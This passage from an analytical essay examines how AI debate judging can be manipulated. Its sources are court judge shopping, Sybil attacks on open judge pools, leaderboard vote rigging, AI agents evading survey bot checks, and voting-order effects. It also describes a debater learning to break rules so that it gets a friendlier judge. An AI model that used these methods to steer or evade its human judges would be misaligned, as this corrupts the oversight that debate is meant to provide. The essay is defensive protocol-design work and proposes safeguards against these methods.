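Anonymity is harder to maintain, however, when designers want a varied jury or a bridging rule, because they need records of their judges and have to keep those records from the debaters. The questions judges ask debaters also give clues about the judges. The models in the dismissal study still predicted 71% to 72% of verdicts correctly with only half of the questionnaire's opinion items, so a few revealing questions from a judge might be enough for a rough forecast.

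No published experiment appears to have tested how well an AI debater can predict a particular human judge's verdict. The nearest evidence is that Rahman and colleagues' AI judges matched the people they imitated two-thirds of the time, which is close to the jury consultants' score.

### Removing a judge or arguing to one

A party that can forecast a judge's decision can try to remove a judge who leans the wrong way, or keep the judge and tailor its arguments. Lawyers do both with jurors. Cleary notes that after the jury is sworn in, consultants use what they know about its members to help shape opening and closing arguments. *The Voir Dire Examination, Juror Challenges, and Adversary Advocacy* (Bermant and Shapard, 1978) distinguishes the "probative" function of questioning jurors, finding out about them, from its "didactic" function, teaching them something.

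To remove judge E, the debater for X only has to know that E will probably vote for Y, but to win E over, it has to know why. A judge who thinks age limits are unjust and one who thinks doctors will misapply them may vote the same way, but the debater would need different arguments to persuade each of them.

The two uses also suit different judges, since removal helps most against a committed opponent and argument helps most with someone undecided. On the invented panel, replacing E, who votes for X one time in ten, with a judge who does so half the time would raise X's chance of winning from 50% to 66%. The strong argument from the earlier calculation would instead raise it to only 55% if it moved E, and to 62% if it moved C.

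If the opponent can also remove a judge, it will remove A, and X's chance returns to 50%. The panel then has three judges at 50%. C is pivotal about 40% of the time instead of 51%, and an argument aimed at C alone gains 9 points instead of 12. So equal strikes can make a panel harder to target. *The Challenge of Peremptory Challenges*, by Schwartz and Schwartz (1996), reaches a related theoretical result: strikes help juries reach a verdict by removing jurors with extreme preferences. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) found that in 277 civil trials, each side's strikes followed jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' choices cancelled out.

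This balance depends on who happens to be in the jury pool. Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proves that under the two most common US rules, strikes make it more likely that a whole jury will come from one end of the ideological range. When the pool is lopsided by chance, the favored side can strike the few people who would have balanced the jury. Flanagan also shows that no strike procedure is guaranteed to make such juries rarer.

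For strikes to balance out, both sides must also predict jurors' votes equally well. Even then, the models in Ford (2010), *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, produce more uniform juries and less accurate verdicts as the number of strikes rises. Part of this distortion grows when lawyers know more about the jurors. A debater that had learned from hundreds of a judge's past verdicts could know more about that judge than any lawyer knows about a juror, so a right to strike judges would be riskier in AI debate than in court.

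## What happens when a party can influence which judge it gets?

A party that can pick its judge leaves much less to chance than a lawyer who strikes a juror, because the lawyer can't choose the replacement. American lawyers use the term judge shopping for filing a case where it is likely or certain to reach a particular judge. Forum shopping is the broader and more accepted practice of choosing a court whose judges look favourable as a group. The Brennan Center, a liberal policy institute, likens forum shopping to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to a prosecutor placing jurors on the panel.

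Courts try to prevent judge shopping by assigning cases at random. Macfarlane (2024) describes random assignment as guaranteeing that a judge cannot pull a particular case onto their own docket and that a party cannot choose who will preside. This stops either side from arranging to benefit from a judge's bias, though it doesn't make any judge less biased. The evidence on how well it works comes from courts, not from AI debates.

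### Courts with one judge to draw from

The United States has 94 federal trial districts, many of them split into divisions. A divided district usually draws a case's judge from the division where the plaintiff filed, so a plaintiff who files in a division with only one judge knows in advance who the judge will be. Bloomberg Law's *One-Judge Divisions Allow Gamesmanship, Politics to Infect Courts* (2024) counted at least 81 divisions with only one or two judges.

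The best-known example is the Northern District of Texas, where Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in the Amarillo division in 2019. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) describes how activist litigators then brought their cases there. Kacsmaryk issued nationwide orders that preserved immigration policies from the first Trump administration, delayed protections for transgender workers and suspended approval of the abortion pill mifepristone.

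Texas shopped for judges more widely. The American Bar Association (2023) cites a court brief on 19 suits that Texas filed against federal policy in 2021 and 2022. Eighteen went to judges appointed by a president of the party opposed to the administration. Seven of those eighteen were in one-judge divisions and eight in two-judge divisions. The count shows that a determined plaintiff could nearly always get the kind of judge it wanted, but not that other judges would have ruled differently.

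### The patent docket in Waco

The Western District of Texas offers a cleaner test because it changed its assignment rule on a known date. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only judge in its Waco division in 2018 and publicised his interest in patent cases. In the year before he arrived, Waco received about three patent suits a quarter. By 2021 it had one in four of the country's patent suits. On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's patent cases be assigned at random among the district's twelve judges.

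Ganglmair and colleagues measured the effect on new disputes, leaving out suits related to a pending case. *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023), by the law firm Goodwin, counted every suit over seven months and compared the total with the same months a year earlier.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| New suits per month, related cases excluded | 76 | 22 |
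| Albright's share of those suits | 100% | 11% |
| All suits in seven months | 540 | 403 |
| Albright's share of all suits | 97% | 49% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that plaintiffs had filed in the district to get Albright. Once their chance of getting him fell to about one in nine, they filed 71% fewer new suits. The last two rows show how much an exception for related cases can weaken random assignment. The district sent a related case to whichever judge already had the earlier one, and Albright had most of the earlier ones. In October 2022 one company filed 18 suits, and all of them went to Albright under this rule. Goodwin adds that related cases do not account for his whole share.

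This exception lasted. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* reports that 48% of one quarter's filings still reached him. In May 2024 the district began requiring anyone who wanted to consolidate patent cases to file a motion giving reasons. RPX's *Judge Albright's Caseload Remained Slim in Q3 Due to Waco Assignment Order* describes an inventor who sued Apple and Google after that change and drew a different judge for each suit.

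Plaintiffs could also file in another district. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* found that two years after the order, one judge in the neighbouring Eastern District had received 645 patent filings in twelve months, compared with Albright's 123.

Plaintiffs sought out Albright partly for procedural reasons. Ganglmair and colleagues found that, among randomly assigned cases, his moved towards trial faster, and the question of whether the invention was patentable at all was less likely to come up. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) makes the same point about the motives for judge shopping in general. A party to an AI debate might likewise look for a judge who asks few questions rather than one who shares its view.

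### A policy without the force of law

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, adopted a policy against judge shopping. According to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action should go to a judge drawn from the whole district. Other cases may still go to a single-judge division. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) objected that this left out patent and bankruptcy cases.

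The policy was only advisory. A federal statute leaves assignment to each court, and ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that the Conference's committee explained within days that it was not issuing a mandate. The Northern District of Texas declined to follow the policy, as CNN (2024) reported. Its chief judge, Godbey (2024), told the Senate majority leader that the statute gives courts "wide latitude". A year earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023) had pointed out that the district covers more than 96,000 square miles, which would make a district-wide draw for every civil case hard to manage. That objection is fair for a local contract dispute but weaker for a suit against a national policy, where having a courthouse nearby matters less.

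Senator Mitch McConnell (2025) defends single-judge divisions in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, arguing that the critics simply dislike the decisions coming out of Texas. That may be true of some critics, but their motives don't affect a plaintiff's power to choose the judge.

Later evidence suggests that the 2024 policy has not worked. Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump and found that plaintiffs on both sides shopped for forums, but only conservatives shopped for judges, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). The Brennan Center attributes this difference partly to opportunity, since most single-judge divisions have conservative judges. The Klermans found no sign that the policy had curbed either practice, though they call the evidence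 limited. They recommend a nationwide random draw for cases of national importance. By September 2026 the Justice Department was itself bringing cases to the Northern District of Texas, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026).

In July 2026 Senator Eric Schmitt introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *BOASBERG Act* (2026), that would make random assignment compulsory. It would also require courts to publish their assignment rules, explain each reassignment in public, report yearly statistics and keep secret which judge is on call for emergencies. But one clause would still let a court assign "cases filed within a division to 1 or more judges", which seems to leave single-judge divisions possible. Court observers doubt that the bill would change much, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited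 Effect*.

### A deck of cards, a fixed plan and a secret program

The bill takes its name from James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. House Republicans had asked how four prominent cases came to Boasberg, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) answered with an unusually full account of how the court assigns cases. The court sorts civil cases into 14 categories and keeps a virtual deck of cards for each, in which every active judge has the same number of cards. A computer draws one card for each new case, and the court refills the deck before it runs out. The court publishes the rules but keeps the contents of each deck secret, so nobody can work out whose card is likely to come next. Boasberg drew 5 of the 145 requests for emergency orders filed between January 20 and June 11, 2025, which does not suggest that anyone steered cases to him.

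The plaintiff picks the category, and the chief judge and semi-retired judges may take fewer cards in some decks. A plaintiff who guessed which decks those were could slightly shift the odds of getting a particular judge. If the plaintiff asks for an emergency order within a week of filing, the court reclassifies the case and adjusts the decks, but the judge stays the same.

Germany assigns judges by rules fixed in advance rather than by chance. Article 101 of its constitution gives everyone the right to their "lawful judge", so before each year begins, every court adopts a plan that allocates future cases by general criteria, such as subject or the first letter of a party's name. This stops officials from hand-picking a judge after seeing the case. It gives less protection against a party who can read the plan and has some control over the facts those criteria depend on.

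Poland has used a computer to assign judges to cases at random since 2018. The Ministry of Justice ran the system and refused to disclose its algorithm to a transparency group, the ePaństwo Foundation, until the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that the algorithm was public information. For much of this time the justice minister was also the chief prosecutor, so outsiders had to trust a draw run by someone with an interest in the cases. An AI company that trained the debaters and drew their judges would have a similar conflict of interest.

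### Were the random panels random?

US appeals courts normally sit in panels of three judges, and researchers long assumed that these courts chose panels at random. *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Levy and Chilton, 2015) tested this assumption by comparing five years of panels from all twelve regional circuits with computer-generated random panels. In several circuits, including the Ninth, the differences were larger than chance would easily explain.

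Panel assignments can depart from chance without anyone rigging them. The blog post *Are panels really random?* (2017) reports that Levy later interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five of these courts and concluded that strictly random selection is "a myth". Mondaq's *How Are Appellate Panels Selected?* lists ordinary reasons for non-random assignment, such as spreading the work evenly, letting judges sit with different colleagues and sending a returning case to the panel that knows it.

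But steering does happen, sometimes for good ends. In the 1960s the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Elbert Tuttle, arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel so that the court would enforce desegregation, according to Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections?*. *A Curious Panel Selection Procedure*, from the conservative think tank EPPC, identifies a structural weakness in the Ninth Circuit, where staff did not separate forming panels from assigning cases to them. This would make it easier to match particular cases with particular panels.

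### The same loopholes in AI debate

In AI debate, the party most likely to shop for a judge is whoever runs the debate and wants a particular answer, because a debater can do so only if the protocol gives it a way to influence which judge it gets.

| Loophole in court | Equivalent in AI debate |
|---|---|
| A related case goes to the judge who has the earlier one | A follow-up question goes back to the panel that gave a welcome verdict |
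| A judge with a conflict of interest steps aside | A debater objects to a judge, or says something that makes the judge seem compromised |
| A plaintiff withdraws a suit and files it again | Someone re-runs the question until a friendly panel appears |
| The division has one or two judges | Only a few people qualify to judge a specialist question |
| The plaintiff chooses the category | Someone rewords the question so that it goes to different judges |

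The hospital question would be easy to reword. "Is it fair to give younger patients priority?" might go to ethicists, while "Which rule for intensive-care beds saves the most years of life?" might go to health economists, who may be more willing to accept X.

A party can gain more from a new draw or another run than from a strong argument. Suppose the protocol draws one judge at random from A to E, so that X wins half the time. If the debater for X can reject one draw after seeing the judge, it rejects D and E, and X's chance of winning rises to 62%. Two rejections raise it to 69% and three to 74%. A majority panel gives little protection. If the protocol draws panels of five from a large pool with equal numbers of each of these types of judge, one rejection still raises X's chance to about 60%. Someone who can see the verdict before asking for another run does even better, since X wins at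 least one of three runs with fresh judges 88% of the time.

A debater could learn to influence which judge it gets without planning to. Suppose designers discard and repeat any debate in which a side breaks a rule, and the debater can tell from a judge's questions that the judge is unfriendly. Breaking a rule would then get the debater a new judge without a penalty, so training would reinforce it. Designers can remove the incentive by scoring the debate as a loss for the side that broke the rule.

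### How to draw judges

The court cases suggest a procedure for drawing judges. None of these steps is exotic, but the order matters.

1. The organisers publish the rules, the wording of the question, the number of runs and a numbered list of eligible judges, using codes instead of names.
2. They choose a secret random number and publish a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but it prevents them from changing it later.
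3. The debaters submit their answers and arguments.
4. A source that nobody involved controls, such as a public lottery, produces a second number. A published formula combines the two numbers and picks the panel.
5. After the verdict, the organisers reveal the secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

If the panel depended only on the organisers' number, they could try many numbers until one produced a panel they liked. If it depended only on the lottery number, anyone with the list of judges could work out the panel as soon as that number was drawn. The list has to be fixed first because reordering it would change who sits on the panel. If the organisers don't reveal their number, they should have to report the run as failed. Otherwise, they could quietly drop any panel they disliked.

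Drawing the panel after the arguments are submitted also keeps debaters from tailoring their case to particular judges. This works fully only when judges read a finished transcript. If judges can question the debaters, the debaters answer after the draw and could tailor those answers to the panel.

Organisers should limit the reasons for re-runs as well as their number. A debate that fails for technical reasons can go back to the same panel. If a second panel is necessary, the organisers should count both verdicts instead of keeping only the later one. If a judge has to step aside, the replacement should come from the original draw. A follow-up question should get a fresh panel by default, because the related-case rule did the most damage in Waco.

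Organisers can check the draws afterwards, as Levy and Chilton did. Waco would have failed such an audit, since Albright's 49% was about six times an equal share. Subtler steering is harder to find. If half the pool leans towards X but judges who lean that way get 55% of the seats in single-judge debates, an auditor needs about 800 debates for an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% threshold. If they get 60%, about 200 are enough. An auditor who tests twelve honest pools at that threshold has a 46% chance of flagging at least one. AI training could easily supply enough debates for an audit. But an audit can't show whether someone steered the draw for one important question, so a draw that outsiders can verify matters most there.

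*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that partial fixes like these won't end judge shopping, and that the only realistic answer may be to give both parties some ability to choose their judge. In AI debate, giving debaters that ability would carry the same risk as giving them a right to strike judges.

Even a perfectly random draw only stops a party from selecting its judge, and a debater can still try to persuade whichever judge is drawn. If the pool is stacked with judges who favor one side, a random draw is also likely to produce one of them, which matters most when anyone may join the pool.

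## How many false judges does it take to capture an open pool?

When anyone may sign up to judge, a party that wants answer X to win can fill the pool with hostile judges, who will vote for X whatever the debaters say. In infiltration, the party recruits real people who favour X or will vote for it in return for something. In a Sybil attack, the party registers many accounts and votes through all of them.

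Recruited judges and fake accounts call for different defences. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would cut a hundred fake accounts run by one person down to one, but it would let in a hundred recruits, since each is a real person.

A debater that can only write arguments can do neither. A person or company with a stake in the answer is more likely to be responsible, though an AI system with internet access might be able to register accounts itself.

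### Why fake accounts are hard to spot

The standard analysis is *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which concerns networks of computers that rely on one another. A system can learn about a newcomer from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from members it has already accepted. Douceur proves that without the authority, the other two sources can't rule out false identities.

Tests fail because they measure resources. A system can make every account solve a puzzle that takes a lot of work, but a party with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as fifty members. If the system tests newcomers one at a time, the party can reuse its resources to add unlimited accounts. Vouching fails because fake members can vouch too. If any five members can admit a newcomer, a party that gets five accounts in can admit as many more as it likes.

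The same reasoning applies to human judges. The time it took to write thoughtful answers used to limit how many accounts one person could run, but language models have largely removed that limit. A trusted authority is not an easy fix either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, and someone also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

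### Taking a majority, or just tilting the result

Suppose 20% of a large pool is hostile and the organisers draw seven judges at random. Hostile judges will hold a majority of the seats about 3% of the time, or about 13% of the time if 30% of the pool is hostile. A larger panel makes this much rarer: with 101 judges and a pool that is 30% hostile, it happens less than once in 50,000 draws.

But hostile judges don't need a majority when the honest judges are divided. If every honest judge is equally likely to vote either way, one hostile judge on a panel of seven raises X's chance of winning from 50% to 66%, because X then needs only three of the other six votes. Ten hostile judges on a panel of 101 raise it to about 85%.

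| Hostile share of the pool | Hostile majority on a panel of seven | X's chance with one judge | X's chance with seven judges | X's chance with 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 55% | 61% | 84% |
| 20% | 3% | 60% | 71% | 98% |
| 30% | 13% | 65% | 80% | over 99% |

The last three columns assume evenly divided honest judges. It is hard to fill most of a big panel with hostile judges but easy to tilt its verdict with a minority of them, for the same reason that a big panel magnifies the effect of an argument that sways everyone. The vote-share reward that Kenton and colleagues used avoids this magnification. If 20% of the pool is hostile, X's average share of the vote rises by ten points, whatever the size of the panel.

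### The square-root pattern

When n honest judges vote like coin flips, the gap between the two sides is typically about √n votes. A hostile bloc of that size can therefore overturn most of the results that would have gone against it, giving X about an 84% chance of winning on any large panel. The bloc needs 10 judges out of 101, 100 out of 10,001, or 1,000 out of a million (0.1% of the panel).

Ben-Or and Linial studied a version of this problem in the 1980s, asking how a group can produce a fair coin flip when some members cheat. They found that letting one member decide is the most vulnerable option when the cheat can choose whom to corrupt. But a single judge drawn at random after the hostile judges have joined is less vulnerable than a panel, as the table shows.

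They also proposed rules that are more robust than a simple majority. One is a nested majority, in which 81 judges vote in groups of three, the 27 results are grouped in threes again, and so on until one result remains. If each judge has a one in nine chance of being hostile and the rest flip coins, X wins about 76% of the time under this rule and 84% under simple majority. But the rule dampens honest leanings just as much. If honest judges pick the better answer five times in nine, that answer wins 76% of the time under the nested rule and 84% under simple majority. A party that could choose its seats would also need only 16 of the 81 to be certain of winning, compared with 41 under simple majority.

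The square-root pattern depends on the honest judges being independent and evenly divided. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* instead assumes that every possible split of the honest votes is equally likely, which is reasonable if the judges share a leaning that nobody knows in advance. Under that assumption, ten hostile judges out of 101 would raise X's chance of winning only to about 55%. If the honest judges clearly prefer Y, the hostile judges have to outnumber Y's margin among the honest votes, which grows in proportion to the size of the panel.

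An open pool is therefore most vulnerable on questions that reliably split its honest members, as contested questions may well do. Judges with firm opposing views make this slightly worse. On the invented panel of A to E, replacing a random member with a hostile judge raises X's chance to 72% on average. The same replacement on a panel of five coin-flippers would raise it to 69%.

### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

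A designer might prefer a false-name-proof rule, under which no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes under other names. This is stricter than strategy-proofness. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that majority voting between two answers is strategy-proof, since nobody gains by voting against their own view, but it is not false-name-proof.

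*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies exactly which rules are possible if they must also treat all answers alike and never leave anyone worse off for having voted. With two answers, the most responsive of these rules picks an answer if everybody votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1. With more answers, the rule picks two of them at random and applies the same test to that pair. The only other variation allowed is to ignore the votes some of the time and choose an answer at random.

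*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short argument for why so few voting rules both resist fake accounts and never leave a real voter worse off for voting. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of a ballot already cast. The copy must not help the original voter, or that voter would gain by opening a second account. It must not hurt them either, or a real person with the same view would do better not to vote. So the copy changes nothing, and the result can depend only on which kinds of ballot are present, not on how many there are of each. A vote of 100 to 1 must therefore be treated the same as a vote of 1 to 1, and a rule that favours neither answer has to toss a coin in both cases.

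Rules like this settle few debates. If each of seven honest judges has a 90% chance of voting for X, they are unanimous only 48% of the time, and one hostile judge can force a coin flip in every debate. Dropping the requirement of equal treatment doesn't help much. A rule that keeps the existing policy unless every judge votes for change is also immune to extra accounts, but it gives a veto to anyone who joins the pool.

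Wagman and Conitzer try to solve this problem by assuming that each extra account costs the voter something. Let c be that cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Under the best rule, a unanimous vote wins outright. In a divided vote, the leading answer wins with probability ½ + c × (its lead), up to certainty. If c is 0.15, a vote of 3 to 2 gives the leader a 65% chance. An extra vote adds at most 0.15 to a side's chance, so its expected benefit is never more than its cost. In a large electorate, this rule nearly always picks the majority's choice, because large votes are rarely close enough for chance to matter.

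That is much better, but a group of voters can break the rule by sharing the cost. In a 2–2 tie, two supporters of X who each add one vote pay 0.15 apiece and raise X's chance from 50% to 80%, so both come out ahead. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that withstands such pacts, but if c is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters prefer X, it contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time in very large votes. The cost of an extra vote must also be large compared with the stake. If winning is worth $100,000 and an account costs $10, then c is 0.0001, and the leader needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning.

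Another approach, from *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020), favours the existing policy by adding imaginary votes for it. In one of the paper's examples, two fake voters want a change and three honest voters oppose it, but only one of the three votes. The change passes by two to one. With two imaginary votes for the existing policy, the change fails by three to two.

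The majority needed to make a change depends on how many votes may be fake. If up to 20% may be fake, a change needs more than 60% of the total, because 20% could be fake and a bare majority of the honest 80% makes up the other 40%. If a third may be fake, a change needs more than two thirds, which is more than all the honest votes combined, so *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) puts the limit on fake votes at one third. This safeguard helps only where there is an existing policy, and it favours hostile judges who want to keep that policy. In the 20% case, if the fakes vote against the change, more than 75% of the honest judges have to vote for it.

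### What has happened in open pools

Nobody appears to have published a test of fake judges in AI debate. Paid online surveys are a useful stand-in, since many let people enrol themselves and earn money for their opinions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to screen out bots and careless people. When told to favour one party, it did so while still reporting its character's political affiliation.

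Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and calculated that 10 to 52 such agents, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents, and the square root of 1,599 is about 40, so they were about as fragile as you would expect from the coin-flip arithmetic.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that the experiment shows what an agent can do inside a survey, but not that it could join a well-run panel and stay there. Some survey companies track each member over time and look for coordinated behaviour, so an agent would need a believable history as well as believable answers. The objection is sound, though one of the critics works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

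The share of AI respondents already in these pools depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, selected five tests that real people rarely fail and ran them on seven platforms. At least one test was failed by 2.4% of people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though some of the online failures may have been people pasting in text. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, also found the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, but its estimates were lower, with agents in 11–16% of responses there and at most 1% elsewhere. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that study and supplied its detection tool, which outsiders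 cannot examine.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that would escape detection. Their tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid only $1. The loss would deter someone who wanted the payment but not someone who wanted a particular verdict, because running ten such judges on a panel of 101 would cost about $62, if their owner could get them in.

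Real judges can have the same effect without anyone planning it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises its participants as ID-checked. In the study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons. But if ten members of a panel of 101 asked the same chatbot for a verdict and copied it, they would tilt the result as much as ten hostile judges.

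Public leaderboards of AI models are closer to AI debate, because visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Researchers have tested vote manipulation by adding votes to copies of past data, not on the live sites. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving a high-ranked model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding hundreds of votes to a record of about 1.7 million improved models' rankings.

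Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that many models could gain two or three places if fake votes made up less than 2% of the total. The number of fake votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of real ones, as expected when honest voters have a settled preference. Large leaderboards are therefore harder to manipulate than they would be if that number grew only with the square root of the real votes. The attacker must also work out which anonymous model is which, but a hostile judge in a debate can skip that step because each side announces its answer.

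Kleros, an online court on the Ethereum blockchain, instead has jurors stake tokens, and the more they stake, the likelier they are to get a seat. A Sybil attack, which here would mean splitting a stake across many accounts, gains nothing, but anyone can buy more tokens. A party with 30% of the staked tokens would hold a majority on about 13% of seven-seat juries, the same as if it had supplied 30% of the judges.

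Kleros also pays jurors who vote with the majority and takes tokens from those who don't. On a contested question, this rewards jurors for guessing the verdict rather than giving their own view, so a bloc that looks likely to win could lead honest jurors to vote with it. Kleros (2026) reports studying lighter penalties for unclear cases and whether someone could place stakes to target particular types of juror. *The Kleros experiment has failed*, by the critic deepfivalue, alleges that an insider voted through several accounts on an insurance claim. The allegation is unproven and would be hard to confirm or refute because Kleros doesn't check who its jurors are.

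### Keeping false judges out

| Defence | Effect on fake accounts | Effect on recruited people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Strong if thorough | None | Judges lose privacy, and people without the right records can't take part |
| Invitation by the organisers | Strong | Depends on who invites | Organisers choose whose views count |
| Random draw from a closed register | Strong | Strong if most people accept | Volunteers can't join |
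| Hidden assignment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Outsiders can see less |
| Cross-checks on behaviour | Partial | Weak | Honest judges with firm views look suspicious |

Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes how the company checks its members' identities. It asks for a mobile number from a major US carrier, matches members to public records such as voter registration, and expects them to answer from the place where they registered. Used on judges, each of these checks would make a fake account more expensive, but together they would also create a file on every judge. A debater that obtained the file could use it to tailor arguments to individual judges. Designers can limit this risk by having a separate body do the checking and pass on only a code for each approved judge.

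Invitation works only if the organisers do the inviting, because letting members invite one another brings back the vouching problem. But if an AI company runs its own debates, controlling the invitations gives it a second way to favour an answer, in addition to running the draw.

A closed register, such as an electoral roll, protects best against both kinds of attack because nobody can volunteer. Westwood thinks polls that sample from lists of addresses are probably immune to AI respondents. Recruits are already on the register, but they are a tiny part of it. In a city of 500,000 adults, 500 recruits would add about a tenth of a percentage point to X's chance on an evenly divided panel of seven. Refusals weaken this protection. If only 5% of ordinary people accept the invitation and every recruit does, the recruits become 2% of those available and add about two points. Paying judges properly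 and following up refusals therefore also make the panel harder to infiltrate.

Under hidden assignment, judges don't learn which debate they will hear until it starts. If judges could choose, 200 hostile judges in a pool of 10,000 could fill every seat on the one debate they cared about. If the organisers assign judges at random and in secret, the same 200 again add only about two points, and nobody can bribe a panel whose members are unknown. Secrecy makes the process harder for outsiders to check while it is running, so the organisers should publish the assignments afterwards in coded form.

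Cross-checks look for accounts that behave oddly. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones, because the only agent that escaped detection was the one whose designer knew all the tests. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model. This is risky on contested questions, because it might remove Judge E, who votes against X nine times in ten out of conviction, and keep a fake judge that votes normally until the debate its owner cares about. Test questions with known answers can show whether a judge is competent, but not whether the judge is working for someone. A patient attacker could also build voting records that place its accounts in opposing camps, which would matter under a bridging rule.

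## Who controls the outcome when there are more than two answers?

A party that can't put false judges on a panel may still be able to decide what the panel votes on. When there are three or more answers, the same honest judges can pick different winners depending on which answers they vote on and in what order. With only two answers, a majority vote gives the party little to exploit once the pair is fixed.

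### Why two answers are the safe case

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two answers that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must treat all judges alike and both answers alike. And if X is tied or ahead and one judge moves towards X, X must win. Such a rule is strategy-proof, because a judge who prefers X can never help X by voting for Y.

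This applies to judges who know which answer they prefer. But the jurors who did better by voting against their own evidence were unsure which verdict they wanted and treated a close vote as a clue.

With three or more answers, the guarantee disappears. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three answers can win. Under every such rule, either one voter always gets their way or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

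Suppose nine judges each name one answer and the most popular answer wins, with ties going to X. Four judges name X and four name Y. The ninth likes Z best and Y second. If the ninth judge votes honestly for Z, X wins the tie, so the judge does better by voting for Y, which then wins five to four.

The theorem guarantees that such situations exist, but not that they are common. The single-judge design is an exception, because a lone judge always gets their way and so has no reason to misreport.

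### Misreporting by voters, shaping by debaters

Two recent papers address strategic behavior by the voters themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers the people who compare AI answers to produce training data. It calls a training method strategy-proof if none of them can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. A looser version allows a small gain. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model a true ranking, let it vote under one of five rules, and calculate whether a different ballot would have served it better. A test like this would be useful wherever AI models serve as judges.

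Debaters don't vote, so the theorem applies to them only indirectly. For example, a debater might tell the ninth judge that Z can't win and ask for a tactical vote. But a debater who influences the list of answers doesn't need any judge to vote tactically, so a strategy-proof rule gives no protection against that influence.

### Three honest judges who go round in a circle

Suppose the hospital is choosing between giving younger patients priority (X), holding a lottery (Y) and serving patients in order of arrival (Z). Three judges rank these policies as follows.

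- Judge 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Judge 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Judge 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Each ranking is reasonable. Judge 1, for example, might dislike arrival order because it favours people who live near the hospital, and Judge 3 might think using a lottery is a way to avoid responsibility. But X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one, so whichever policy the panel adopts, a majority would prefer another. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, call this a Condorcet cycle.

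If the panel votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if judges vote honestly | Winner if judges look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Winner against Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | Winner against X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Winner against Y | Y | X |

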